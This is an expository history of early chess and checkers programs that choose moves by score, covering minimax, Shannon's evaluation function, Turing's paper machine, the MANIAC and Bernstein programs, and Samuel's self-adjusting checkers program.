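# How Game-Playing Programs Choose by Score, and How That Became a Model of Machine Choice

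## Games as trees of positions, and the four views of how a machine should choose

Many early programs for games such as chess and checkers chose moves by score. The program worked out which positions could follow from the current one, gave each a number, and played the move that guaranteed the best score. Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) explained how a general-purpose computer could do this. Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) described a program that also revised its own scoring as it played. Shannon, who worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, hoped that a chess program would lead to machines for routing telephone calls, translating languages and making simplified military decisions. Samuel, at IBM, used checkers to study how to make a computer learn.

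Machines that played chess, or seemed to, are older than computers. In 1769 Baron von Kempelen of Vienna exhibited a famous one that was a hoax, with a human player hidden inside. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) describes a genuine machine that the Spanish engineer Torres y Quevedo designed around 1890, which played only the ending of king and rook against king. Explicit rules can always produce a satisfactory move in that ending, but nobody has such rules for the whole game, so the programs of the 1950s needed another way to choose. What they were attempting is easiest to see in a game small enough to work out completely.

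### Positions, plies and trees

The games discussed here have two players with opposed interests who take turns. They use no dice or shuffled cards, and both players can see everything that has happened so far. This definition excludes backgammon, which uses dice, and Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which the players do not see each other's moves.

A position is the full state of a game at one moment, including whose turn it is. In chess, Shannon also includes some of the game's history: whether the kings and rooks have moved, which decides whether castling is still legal; what the last move was, which decides whether a pawn may make the special capture called en passant; and how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move, because the game is a draw after fifty such moves.

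A move takes the game from one position to the next. Chess players often count White's move and Black's reply together as one move, which makes a phrase like "three moves deep" ambiguous. Samuel's term "ply" avoids this because it means one move by one player, so three moves for each side make six plies. Marsland is not sure where Samuel found the word, but guesses that it is a contraction of "play" or comes from the layers of plywood.

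A game tree starts at the present position and has a line for each legal move, leading to the position that results. Each of those positions branches in the same way. If every position allows *W* moves, the layer *D* plies down contains *W*^*D* positions. Six plies lead to 64 positions with two moves at each turn, and to 729 million with thirty, which is roughly the figure for chess. Some games have trees narrow enough to follow to the end, and Marsland gives the example of Fox and Geese, which has fewer than ten moves at a turn. The tree for checkers is too large for this. Samuel estimated that exploring it completely would involve perhaps 10^40 choices of move and take 10^21 centuries at three billion choices per second. The tree for chess is much larger still.

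### Working backward from the end

In one simple game, two players take turns removing one or two sticks from a pile, and whoever takes the last stick wins. A position in this game is just the number of sticks left and whose turn it is.

We can find out who wins from seven sticks by working backward from an empty pile. With no sticks left, the player to move has lost, because the opponent has just taken the last one. With one or two, the player to move takes them all and wins. With three, the player must leave one or two, so the opponent wins. With four or five, the player can leave three and win. Each result depends only on the results for smaller piles.

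| Sticks left | Piles the player can leave | Result for the player to move | Winning move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | lost | none |
| 1 | 0 | won | take 1 |
| 2 | 1 or 0 | won | take 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 1 | lost | none |
| 4 | 3 or 2 | won | take 1 |
| 5 | 4 or 3 | won | take 2 |
| 6 | 5 or 4 | lost | none |
| 7 | 6 or 5 | won | take 1 |

The lost piles are 0, 3, 6 and every later multiple of three. Taking one or two sticks from a multiple of three cannot leave another multiple of three, but from any other pile a player can always leave one by taking the remainder after division by three. So a player who faces 100 sticks takes one and has a won game. The player doesn't need a tree, which grows quickly even in this game. Play can run in 21 different ways from seven sticks and in 1,346,269 ways from thirty.

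An evaluation function is a rule that gives any position a numerical score without looking further ahead. "Lost if divisible by three" is an exact evaluation function, meaning that it always gives the true result under best play. Shannon writes such a function as +1 for a won position, 0 for a drawn one and −1 for a lost one. His example is Nim, in which a player may take any number of matches from one of several piles. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under the other, and every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move has lost. For instance, piles of one, two and three are 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the player to move loses against good play. A machine with an exact function need only score each position it can reach in one ply and move to the best. Westinghouse built such a machine for Nim and showed it at the New York World's Fair.

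The backward argument works even without a neat formula. In any game of this class that must end, a position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. Otherwise it is a draw. Since the fifty-move rule forces chess to end, every chess position also has an exact value: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. Maschler, Solan and Zamir prove this at the start of their textbook *Game Theory*, and add that nobody yet knows which of the three holds for the opening position.

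Many textbooks credit the backward argument to the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who asked in 1913 whether the value of a chess position could be defined objectively, without reference to an imagined perfect player. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, found that his paper gives such a definition but uses a different method, based on the sets of continuations that let White win, or hold out, however Black replies. The first proof that works backward from the end of the game seems to be the one John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, in the book on game theory that Shannon cites.

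A position can have an exact value that nobody is able to compute, and sometimes we can still prove something about that value. Shannon gives the example of chess with a rule that lets players pass. White can then always get at least a draw, although the proof doesn't show how to play the rest of the game. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the mirror image of the position White just faced. White had no winning move there, so Black has none either.

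Under exact values, a winning advantage of one pawn is also worth precisely as much as a winning advantage of a queen. Shannon imagines two chess players of unlimited intellect who look at the pieces for a moment, and then either one resigns or they agree to a draw. Human players, and the machines he had in mind, need a number that distinguishes easy wins from difficult ones.

### Minimax

Each label in the sticks table describes the position for the player about to move, so the point of view switches at every ply. Minimax uses the same backward reasoning but keeps to the machine's point of view, so high numbers are good for the machine and low numbers are good for the opponent. A position gets the highest number among the positions one move later if the machine is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is to move.

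Suppose the machine faces four sticks. A game counts +1 if the machine takes the last stick and −1 if the opponent does.

- If the machine takes one stick, the opponent faces three and must leave two or one. The machine then clears the pile, so both replies are worth +1, and the lower of them is +1.
- If the machine takes two, the opponent can take the other two (−1) or take one and leave the last stick to the machine (+1). The lower is −1.

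The machine compares +1 with −1 and takes one stick. In symbols, if *s*(*i*, *j*) is the score after the machine's move *i* and the opponent's reply *j*, the machine plays the *i* for which the minimum of *s*(*i*, *j*) over all *j* is greatest. The order matters because the opponent picks *j* after seeing *i*. The machine should not simply head for the highest score anywhere in the tree because, as Samuel points out, reaching it would require the opponent's cooperation.

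Programmers often prefer a version that scores each position from the viewpoint of the player to move. They reverse the sign of every score as it passes up a ply. The program still chooses the same move, but, as Marsland notes, it only needs to take maximums.

Minimax assumes that the opponent always finds the reply that is worst for the machine. When the scores are exact, the machine is guaranteed at least the score of the move it chooses, since a weaker opponent can only let it do better. But minimax on exact scores does not favor moves that might lead the opponent into a mistake. With three sticks left, the machine loses against best play whichever move it makes, so both moves score −1 and minimax does not prefer either. A person would take one stick, because the opponent might then carelessly take one of the remaining two, leaving the last one for the machine. Taking two sticks leaves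 a single stick, which the opponent has to take, winning the game.

The procedure does not require exact numbers at the bottom of the tree, which made it useful for chess. Shannon illustrates it with a small tree in which White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and the nine resulting positions have rough scores. After Black's best replies, White's three moves score +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. The +1 is the backed-up score of the starting position, meaning that it was carried back from a later position, whereas a direct score comes from applying the evaluation function to the position itself. *Chess Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1988, reprinted from 1958) describes an early program that worked this way. It looked two moves ahead for each side, scored the positions it reached by adding up material (the pieces on the board)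 and mobility (the freedom to move them), and chose by minimax.

### What the machines could do, and why their designers chose games

Shannon wrote before he had a machine to test his plan on. Time was a bigger obstacle than memory. He calculated that 256 bits would store the positions of the pieces, and that about 3,000 bits of working space, apart from the program itself, would be enough to look three moves ahead for each side. But looking that far ahead required about a billion evaluations. Even at a millionth of a second each, which he called very optimistic, the machine would need more than 16 minutes per move.

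It was very optimistic. The IBM 704, which ran Samuel's checkers program, could perform up to 12,000 floating-point additions a second, according to a reader's note on the reprint of Samuel's paper. One addition therefore took about 83 millionths of a second, and scoring a position takes many operations. Samuel stored a checkers position in four of the machine's 36-bit words and usually limited the program to about 30 seconds a move. The program could follow a few lines of play much further than the rest, but the memory set aside for looking ahead was full at ply 20. The chess program of Newell, Shaw and Simon ran on another computer, the JOHNNIAC at the RAND Corporation, and took more than an hour over each move, according to Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers. According to Marsland, the first computer-chess model of the decade was simulated by hand, and the first full working program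 did not appear until 1958.

Shannon chose a problem as large as chess, despite the slow machines, for several reasons. The legal moves and the goal are sharply defined, the problem is neither trivial nor hopeless, the separate squares and moves suit a digital machine, and people generally believe that playing well takes thought. Samuel's reasons for choosing a game overlapped with these. He wanted an activity with no known method that guarantees success, definite rules, a definite goal and at least one intermediate sign of progress, such as the number of pieces. He also wanted a body of human knowledge to test the program against, and human opponents, who would make the work more interesting and might convince people who did not believe that a machine could learn. He chose checkers over chess because its simpler rules let him concentrate more on learning.

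Samuel admitted that many economically important problems lack definite rules. This matters when applying conclusions about games to other kinds of decision. A checkers program is given its legal moves and the definition of winning, whereas much of the difficulty in ordinary decisions is working out what the options are and what counts as success.

### Four views of how to choose

Perfect chess was out of reach and merely legal chess was easy, so designers aimed for something in between. Edgar Allan Poe had overlooked this middle ground when he argued that von Kempelen's automaton must have a man inside, because it sometimes lost and a true machine would always win. He was right about the man, but Shannon remarks that the argument is bad, because a machine that wins occasionally is far easier to design than one that always wins. How a machine should choose when it cannot play perfectly was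 an open question, with four notable answers by about 1960.

Shannon and the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a program look some way ahead, score the positions it finds there with a rough evaluation function, and play the move that minimax picks. Samuel kept that way of choosing but let the program adjust the weights by which its evaluation function multiplies each feature of a position before adding up the results. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon doubted that a player with limited time should look for the best move, and had their program accept the first one that was good enough. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, warned that a machine might score well and still defeat its builders' purpose.

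Three disputes recur in these views and the later work that grew out of them. The first is whether a program's score is the goal it pursues or only a forecast of a result that lies beyond its search. The second is whether looking further ahead can make up for a rough score. The third is how much of artificial intelligence's picture of an agent as something that maximizes a quantity comes from these programs.

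## Shannon and Turing: score the positions, then pick the best move

### Why exact values are out of reach

The first reason to choose chess moves by a rough score is that the game has too many possible lines of play to check them all. A typical position allows about 30 legal moves, so one move by White and one reply by Black give roughly 1,000 possibilities. A game of 40 such pairs gives 1,000^40, or 10^120, possible lines. Shannon wrote that a machine checking one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move, though his own figures come to about 10^106 years.

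In principle, a machine could avoid the calculation by looking up the correct move in a dictionary of every chess position. Shannon estimated the number of entries as 64! / (32! (8!)² (2!)⁶), or roughly 10^43. This is the number of ways to place all 32 pieces on 64 squares, treating pieces of the same type and color as interchangeable. The estimate includes some illegal arrangements and omits every position that follows a capture, but nobody could build a dictionary close to that size.

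A machine that only follows the rules of chess is easy to build but plays very badly. Shannon played a few games against a procedure that picked legal moves at random, and he usually checkmated it within four or five moves. He put its chance of beating Mikhail Botvinnik, then the world champion, at about 10^−75. To play well, a machine needs a way to tell a promising position from a poor one long before the game ends.

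Good players can judge a position without knowing its exact value. They look at the pieces, the pawn formation and the freedom to move, and Shannon observed that stronger players make better judgments. He also noticed that most maxims in chess books are claims about how to evaluate a position. "Put rooks on open files," for example, means that a position with a rook on an open file is better, other things being equal. Much of the knowledge required for a scoring rule was therefore already in print, and a programmer could turn it into numbers.

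A score built from such maxims can take almost any value in a range, not just the three exact ones. It can therefore separate easy wins from difficult ones, a distinction that a player who makes mistakes needs.

### The formula

Shannon's example of a rough evaluation function for a position P amounts to this:

f(P) = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

Each Δ means White's count minus Black's, so ΔQ is +1 if White has one more queen than Black. A positive total favors White.

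| Letter | What it counts | Points for each |
|---|---|---|
| K | kings | 200 |
| Q | queens | 9 |
| R | rooks | 5 |
| B, N | bishops and knights | 3 |
| P | pawns | 1 |
| D | doubled pawns, which share a file with another pawn of their color | −0.5 |
| S | backward pawns, which have fallen behind their neighbors so that no pawn can defend them | −0.5 |
| I | isolated pawns, which have no pawn of their color on a neighboring file | −0.5 |
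| M | legal moves (mobility) | 0.1 |

The dots stand for terms that Shannon left out of the example. His appendix suggests several, including control of the center, weak pawns near the king, and passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can stop from promoting.

The king's weight of 200 is large enough that nothing else on the board can outweigh it. One side's other pieces add up to 39 points at the start of the game, and even a player who promoted all eight pawns to queens would have only 103. Shannon described the weight as an artificial way to include checkmate, and said that any number larger than the rest of the sum would do. Because nobody actually captures a king in chess, ΔK is always zero unless the program counts a checkmated king as lost. The formula thus gives the object of the game a very large weight and adds it to features that usually help a player achieve it.

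A small endgame shows how the sum works. Chess players name each square by its column, lettered a to h from White's left, and its row, numbered 1 to 8 from White's side. White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a rook on a2 and pawns on a3, f7, g7 and h7.

- Each side has one king and one rook, so these terms come to 0.
- White has three pawns and Black has four, which gives −1.
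- Black's pawn on a3 is isolated, and White has no weak pawns. This gives −0.5 × (0 − 1) = +0.5.
- White has 20 legal moves: 12 with the rook, 6 with the pawns and 2 with the king. Black would have 14: 6 with the rook, which its own pawn hems in, 6 with the pawns and 2 with the king. This gives 0.1 × (20 − 14) = +0.6.

The total is +0.1, which is practically level. A chess player would object that the short formula adds nothing for Black's pawn on a3 being two steps from becoming a queen. But if it is White's turn, neither the level score nor the pawn matters, because White can move the rook to d8 and give checkmate. Black's own pawns shut in the king, and Black's rook cannot get back to help. That single ply raises the score from +0.1 to about +200. Having the program try the move and score the result is simpler than adding a term for weak back rows, and then another for the next trap of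 this kind.

### Where the weights come from

The 0.5 and the 0.1 were Shannon's rough estimates, and he wanted experiments to settle the relative values. He expected almost any chess principle to have a counterexample, because the principles generalize from many games and "only have a kind of statistical validity."

Slater (1950), in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, looked for those statistics in master games played between 1914 and 1933. If a kind of position led to *w* wins for White, *b* wins for Black and *d* draws, he gave it the value (*w* − *b*)/(*w* + *d* + *b*). This rough score is an average of past results, on the same scale as an exact score, from −1 to +1. White's average was +0.27 when White was a pawn ahead at the 20th move, and −0.21 when Black was. A value of +0.27 could come from 45 wins, 37 draws and 18 losses in a hundred games.

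Material is not much help early in a game, because only 98 of 350 games had produced a material advantage by the 20th move. Slater therefore studied mobility in 380 games where material was still level at that point. The average result rose roughly linearly with the lead in mobility. When he tested predictions of the result, random guessing gave an error of 89 points per hundred games, as expected if mistaking a win for a draw counts as one point and mistaking a win for a loss counts as two. Using mobility reduced the error to 63 points, and adding material reduced it to 55.

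That leaves a large error, but no evaluation of the 20th move could remove all of it, because players later spoil won games and lose drawn ones. Slater used world champion Alexander Alekhine's notes on tournament games to estimate these later mistakes alone at 40 points per hundred. He concluded that a computer might play tolerable strategic chess if, apart from immediate tactics, it simply tried to gain more mobility than its opponent.

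Slater presented the work at a London symposium. *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer* includes responses from MacDonald, Stumpers and Turing, among others. Turing accepted that mobility is a useful measure of who stands better in normal play, but denied that a player should therefore try to maximize it. He compared that reasoning to studying the laundry of successful men and concluding that one can get ahead by sending more shirts to the wash. Slater replied that a lead in mobility usually appears several moves before any other sign of strategic advantage.

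Slater's reply supports mobility as a way to predict who will win, but it does not answer Turing's objection. The masters in his sample were trying to win, and they gained mobility along the way. A program that pursued mobility for its own sake would reach different kinds of positions, where the masters' results might not hold. This is less of a problem for Shannon's formula, because mobility is only one of several terms and ten extra legal moves count for no more than a pawn.

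### From a score to a move

Shannon's small tree, in which White's best move scored +1, covered only one move by White and one reply by Black. When the program looks two moves ahead for each side, it alternates twice between highest and lowest:

maxᵢ minⱼ maxₖ minₗ f(Pᵢⱼₖₗ)

Here Pᵢⱼₖₗ is the position after White's move *i*, Black's reply *j*, White's second move *k* and Black's second reply *l*. The formula lists the choices in the order of play, but the program calculates from right to left. For each sequence of the first three moves, it finds Black's second reply with the lowest score. It then finds White's second move with the highest of these lowest scores, and works back in the same way to the present position.

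Shannon also explained how a computer that handles only numbers could do this. Each square holds a number from −6 to +6, where the size shows the kind of piece, the sign shows its color, and 0 means the square is empty. Another number, λ, is +1 on White's turn and −1 on Black's. To list a bishop's moves, the program steps along each diagonal and multiplies the number on each square by λ. If the result is zero, the square is empty, so the program records the move and takes another step. If it is negative, the square holds an enemy piece, so the program records the capture and stops. If it is positive, the square holds one of the player's own pieces, so the program stops without recording a move.

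Similar routines list the moves of the other pieces. The program tries each move and discards any that would leave its own king in check. A master routine then scores the resulting positions. It can compare each new score with the best so far and keep the better one, so it does not have to store every position.

These instructions contain no plan of attack and no concept of a sacrifice, but Shannon expected the machine to play "brilliantly" up to its limits. It would give up its queen whenever the search showed that it would win back more material, or give checkmate, within the moves it examined. Perhaps the most attractive feature of choosing by score is that comparing totals can produce moves that people admire as imaginative, without the programmer having to foresee them.

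### Examining every move, or only some

Shannon called a program type A if it examines every line of play to the same fixed depth. He thought such a program would be slow and weak. He estimated, very optimistically, that searching three moves deep for each side would take 16 minutes per move, or at least ten hours for the machine's half of a 40-move game. The search also stops at the set depth even if a player is in check or in the middle of an exchange.

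Stopping there can make the score meaningless. In the endgame above, suppose Black's rook takes the pawn on f2 on the last ply of the search. White now has two pawns against four, so the material score is −2. But the white king can recapture at once, which leaves White with an extra rook and a score of +3. If the search stops between the two captures in an exchange of queens, the score is wrong by nine points. Programmers later used the name "horizon effect" for errors caused by stopping a search too soon.

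People search more selectively than the type A program, which would score about a billion positions before choosing a move. One chess master, thinking aloud at the request of the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, considered just 44. Shannon's alternative, type B, adds two rules that make a program more selective.

The first rule determines where a line of play may end. Shannon wanted to score only quiescent positions, in which no capture or other forcing sequence is under way. He defined a function g(P) that equals 1 if a piece is attacked by a less valuable piece or by more pieces than defend it, or if there is a check on a square that the opponent controls. Otherwise it equals 0. The program follows a line until g(P) is 0, but always goes at least two moves deep and never more than about ten.

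The other rule decides which moves to examine. Before exploring a move M in position P, the program scores it with a function h(P, M). Checks, captures, attacking moves and moves that bring pieces into play get high values, defensive moves get medium values, and most others get low ones. At first the program considers all of its own moves, but the value a move needs to be examined rises with depth, so the search follows fewer branches as it goes deeper.

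The filter is risky because a strong move can look terrible at first. Shannon warned that it must not discard moves that leave a piece open to capture, since the opponent may be unable to take the piece safely. A type B program can skip the best move on the board because h gave it a low number, a risk that a type A program avoids by examining every move within its fixed depth.

In the discussion that includes the remarks of MacDonald and colleagues, the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that the size of the tree varies enormously if a program follows every forceful line until it reaches a quiet position. One analysis might take a tenth of a second and another a hundred years. He proposed that the program check its chess clock and follow only the more forceful moves when time runs short.

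Shannon considered even a type B program rather crude. He compared his machines to a beginner who knows some principles and calculates with tremendous energy and accuracy but has no experience of the game. A chess master recognizes hundreds or perhaps thousands of standard situations, which direct the search toward promising moves. Shannon thought a program based on such patterns would be much more efficient, but somebody would have to define every pattern exactly, with all its exceptions. Since a computer is fast and accurate but poor at recognizing things, he thought it should calculate more than people do, with some selection to avoid waste, rather than copy human players for the sake of it.

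### Turing's paper machine and Wiener's sketch

Turing had a similar design by 1948, when no computer could run it. *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"* (Friedel and Kasparov, 2017) describes the rules he wrote with his friend David Champernowne. A pawn counted 1 point, a knight 3, a bishop 3½, a rook 5 and a queen 10. Defended pieces earned extra points, and pawns earned 0.2 for each row they had advanced. Castling, giving check and threatening mate also earned points.

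Turing and Champernowne scored the mobility of a queen, rook, bishop or knight as the square root of the number of moves it could make, counting each capture as two moves. The first available move is worth a whole point, but the tenth adds only 0.16. This rewards freeing a trapped piece more than giving an active piece more room, whereas in Shannon's formula every additional move is worth the same. To measure the danger to a king, they imagined a queen of the same color on its square and subtracted the square root of the number of moves that queen would have, so the deduction grew as more lines to the king opened.

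The search was selective, much like Shannon's type B. Champernowne recalled that he and Turing focused mostly on which moves the program should follow up. It had to pursue captures at least until no further capture was possible, a state Turing called "dead." It followed checks and other forcing moves further, and dropped moves that seemed pointless.

Turing ran the program himself with pencil and paper. Friedel and Kasparov give the time per move as fifteen to twenty minutes in one place and more than half an hour in another. The program beat Champernowne's wife, who was a beginner, and in 1952 it lost in 29 moves to Turing's colleague Alick Glennie. Many years later, a team at the software company ChessBase turned the rules into a working program and tried to reproduce the game with Glennie. Their version's moves differed from Turing's in ten places, including the first move.

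Turing opened by moving the pawn in front of his king two squares and noted that every other move scored lower, but under his own rules, moving it one square scores about 0.2 higher. The shorter move scores 0.2 less for the pawn, but it opens one square instead of two to the imaginary queen, so the deduction for danger to the king is 1 instead of √2, or about 1.4. Mathias Feist, who wrote the new program, concluded that Turing had never worked out the score of the shorter move, because any chess player can see that the king is in no danger at the start. Donald Michie, who had worked with Turing during the war, told the team to look for the mistake in Turing's work instead of the program. Champernowne admitted that he and Turing had been "a bit slapdash."

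The game ended when Turing's queen took a pawn, Glennie pinned the queen against the king with his rook, and Turing resigned for the machine. The ChessBase version would have moved a rook instead, so the blunder was apparently Turing's own mistake. The game is therefore weak evidence of how strong the rules were. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, guessed that a modern computer using them could beat most amateurs at five seconds a move. The opening does show a fault in the rules, which count danger to the king even when no enemy piece is close enough to threaten it.

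Wiener also described choice by minimax in 1948, in a short note in *Cybernetics*, which Shannon lists among his references. He proposed a machine that would try all its own moves and all the opponent's replies for two or three moves ahead. Checkmating the opponent would score highest and being checkmated lowest, while captures, checks and other recognizable events would score close to what a good player would give them. He predicted that such a machine would probably beat a careless player and almost certainly lose to a careful and proficient one, but might still play as well as most people.

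According to MacDonald and colleagues, Stumpers told the London symposium that he had talked with Max Euwe, another former world champion, and that both doubted even Shannon's complicated machine would play better than an average club member. Turing wanted fewer predictions and more experiments. He said anyone with a board and a set of rules could act as a chess machine, and recommended doing so as "easy, instructive and entertaining."

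### The first programs that ran

Shannon built a chess machine from electrical relays in 1949. It could handle up to six pieces and replied in ten to fifteen seconds, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* page. Programs that could play a whole game on a general-purpose computer appeared later in the 1950s. One examined every move on a smaller board, and another examined a few moves on the full board.

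Los Alamos National Laboratory's *MANIAC and Los Alamos Chess* (2023) describes the program that Paul Stein, Stanislaw Ulam and three colleagues ran in 1956 on MANIAC, a computer that had done calculations for thermonuclear weapons. The program played on a six-by-six board, without bishops, castling or the pawn's opening double step. They estimated that this made the tree 16 times smaller over four plies, the same reduction as halving the number of moves at each turn. MANIAC could then look two moves ahead for each side in about 10 minutes. The same search in ordinary chess would have taken more than two and a half hours.

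This was a type A program. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, it used plain minimax and fitted into 600 words of machine code. The score included only material and mobility, because Stein and Ulam wanted to know how well a program could play using just those two features. They made a pawn worth eight legal moves, whereas Shannon's formula made it worth ten.

The program first played against itself, and the game was clumsy. White wasted time and Black missed a win, so the scientists gave mobility more weight. Martin Kruskal, a Princeton mathematician and skilled player, then beat the program easily and could predict its moves. In the third game, the program beat a member of the laboratory's staff who had learned chess a week earlier. These results fit Wiener's prediction, but three games are very few, and the only player the program beat was a beginner.

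Alex Bernstein, a mathematician and chess player, led the IBM group that wrote the chess program for the full board. History of Information, a reference website, dates it to around 1957 and calls it the first complete chess program. It ran on the IBM 704, the computer Samuel used for checkers, and followed Shannon's type B strategy. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, it chose the seven most plausible moves in each position and searched four plies in about 8 minutes. Its score combined material, mobility, control of squares and defense of the king.

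Seven moves at each of four plies lead to 7^4, or 2,401, end positions. All 30 moves at each ply would have led to 810,000, so the filter discarded more than 99.7 percent of them. Even then, 8 minutes is a fifth of a second per end position, including the time spent choosing plausible moves. Shannon had allowed a millionth of a second for an evaluation. On such slow machines, a program for ordinary chess had to ignore most moves to look even two moves ahead for each side.

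Bernstein's program could beat an inexperienced player, much as MANIAC had. These early programs support a modest version of Shannon's claim, that a rough score and a shallow search are enough for recognizable chess and sometimes for a win against a beginner. They do not show which strategy is better, because the Los Alamos and Bernstein programs played different games and scored positions differently. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, most programmers preferred type B until the 1970s, when faster computers and more efficient search methods allowed type A programs to overtake type B programs. Most current programs are closer to type A but still search some lines more deeply than others.

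Both programs kept the weights that people had given them. When MANIAC's first game went badly, the scientists had to change the mobility weight themselves. Shannon had foreseen that a machine with fixed rules would always make the same move in the same position, so an opponent who beat it once could repeat the game and win every time. To make the machine harder to exploit, he suggested that it choose at random among moves with nearly equal scores and play its opening moves from a stored list, though this would not make it any better at chess.

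Shannon (1950) wrote in *Scientific American* that the machine's chief weakness was that it could not learn from its mistakes. He had considered a higher-level program that would adjust the weights according to the results of games, but he thought no method so far was very practical. Bernstein and his colleague Michael Roberts described their program in the same magazine in 1958 and still had only "some glimmerings of ideas" about how a machine might avoid repeating its mistakes.

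## Samuel: let the machine adjust its own scoring

The higher-level program Shannon had in mind would make small changes to the weights, let the machine play, and keep the values that won the highest percentage of games. This is slow, because each game yields only one result. It takes roughly 400 games to tell a program that wins 55 percent of the time from one that wins half. The games in which Samuel trained his checkers program averaged 68 moves, so at 30 seconds a move, testing a single change to the weights over 400 games would take more than nine days. Samuel instead compared the program's own scores at different points in a game, which gave him about 20 corrections per game without waiting to see who won.

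Samuel worked on checkers programs in his spare time. His first ran in 1952, and by 1955 he had one that learned, which appeared on television on February 24, 1956. Other researchers were trying to train randomly connected networks, loosely modeled on nerve cells, by reward and punishment. Samuel thought this approach might eventually lead to general-purpose learning machines, but that practical ones were a long way off. He preferred a program designed to learn specific things, even though someone would have to rewrite it for every new task.

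### The program before it learned

Each player in checkers starts with 12 men, which move diagonally forward. A man that reaches the far side of the board becomes a king and can also move backward. Pieces capture by jumping over an enemy piece, and a player who can jump must do so. A player who cannot move loses.

Samuel's program normally looked at least three plies ahead. It scored a position at that depth unless the last move was a jump, the next move would be a jump, or a player could offer an exchange. From the fifth ply on, it continued only while there was a jump to make, so it usually scored quiescent positions, as Shannon had recommended. Scoring one position with 16 features took 7.5 milliseconds, so the program could score at most 4,000 positions in 30 seconds.

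The most important feature in the score was the piece advantage, in which a king counted 3 and a man 2. Samuel calculated it so that an even trade raised the score when the program was ahead and lowered it when the program was behind, which usually suits checkers. He regarded the features with smaller weights as intermediate goals. For example, a player with more freedom to move tends to gain pieces later, and a player with more pieces tends to win.

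### Rote learning

Samuel tried two ways of learning. In the simpler one, rote learning, the program saved the positions that came up in play, each with the backed-up score from its search. Suppose the program always searches three plies. If a saved position turns up at the bottom of a later search, the program can use the saved score, which already reflects three plies of search, so it effectively looks six plies ahead. It then saves the new result, and a later search that reaches that position at the bottom effectively looks nine plies ahead.

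According to Samuel's paper, the program recorded each position's backed-up score, so a position could keep a good score even if the program went on to lose. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* instead describes the program as recording whether each position eventually led to a win or a loss.

Rote learning created an unexpected problem in won endings. Two kings can beat one king from almost any position. Once the program has stored all these positions as wins, every move appears to win, so the program has no reason to prefer the one that makes progress and can play on indefinitely without finishing the game. Samuel solved this by shrinking the score slightly each time the program passed it back one ply. If a win is worth 100 and each ply takes off 1, a win five plies away is worth 95 and a win nine plies away is worth 91, so the program chooses the quicker one. If it is losing, it compares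 −95 with −91 and chooses the slower loss. Samuel called this a "sense of direction" and reported that several early attempts at learning had failed without it.

He also had to stop the collection from growing too large to search. The program stored every position as if Black were to move, reversing the colors when necessary, which saved nearly half the space. It also deleted positions that it did not use. Each position had an age, which rose by one about every 20 moves and halved whenever the program referred to the position. The program deleted a position when its age reached a maximum.

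The weights stayed fixed during these tests, so Samuel first needed a reasonable set. He tried several on published games between masters and measured how well the program agreed with the moves in the books. His measure was

C = (L − H) / (L + H)

where L is the number of legal moves that the program rated below the book move and H is the number that it rated above. C is 1 if the program always puts the book move first and −1 if it always puts it last. The poorest set of weights scored 0.2, and the set he chose scored about 0.6. It used only four features: piece advantage, mobility, the number of squares on which a side would lose a piece without getting one back, and a mixture of center control and how far the men had advanced.

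The program collected about 53,000 positions by playing itself and many people, including several masters, and by following many book games. By then it played the opening very well and recognized most won and lost endings many moves in advance, but its middle game had not improved much. Samuel rated it as a rather better-than-average novice. Openings repeat often and endings have few pieces, whereas a middle-game position may never come up again. He estimated that the program would need at least 20 times as many positions to improve its middle game significantly. At the average size of his records, these would take up about four million words of storage, and he thought the IBM 704 could search only about one million effectively.

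### Learning by generalization

Samuel's other method, which he called learning by generalization, needed no store of positions because it kept what the program had learned in the weights. He gave the program a list of 38 features besides the piece advantage. It used 16 of them at a time and held the other 22 in reserve. For each feature, the program compared the two sides' counts. These are some of the simpler ones:

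| Feature | What the program counted for each side |
|---|---|
| King center control | kings on the eight central squares |
| Undenied mobility | squares the side could move to, minus those where it would lose the piece without an exchange |
| Exposure | pieces with an empty square on both sides along a diagonal |
| Hole | empty squares with three or more of the side's pieces around them |
| Back-row bridge | one point for holding two key squares on the back row while the opponent had no kings |

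Eleven of the 38 features combined two simple ones. One such feature might equal 1 when a side was ahead in mobility but not in center control, and 0 otherwise. Pairing all 27 simple features in this way would have produced 1,404 combinations, far too many to try at once.

The program trained by playing against itself, as two players Samuel named Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights during each game, while Beta kept its weights fixed. If Alpha won, or was ahead when the game stopped, Beta received Alpha's scoring polynomial for the next game. If Beta won, Alpha received a black mark. After three black marks, the program set the weight of Alpha's leading feature to zero. Samuel wanted a drastic change because Alpha might have reached a set of weights that no small change could improve, even though a much better set existed.

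Alpha also needed a way to judge its scoring during a game. Samuel recognized a logical difficulty, because Alpha's only measure of a position was the scoring polynomial he was trying to improve. He used the search to solve this. A backed-up score takes later moves into account, so it should be more reliable than a direct score from the same polynomial. Alpha could therefore treat the backed-up score as a correction to the direct one.

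- Alpha scores the present position and saves the result, including how much each feature contributed.
- Alpha moves and Beta replies.
- Alpha searches ahead to choose its next move, which gives the new position a backed-up score.
- The program subtracts the saved score from the backed-up score. Samuel called the difference delta.
- The program checks whether each feature's contribution to the saved score had the same sign as delta, and adjusts the features' weights accordingly.

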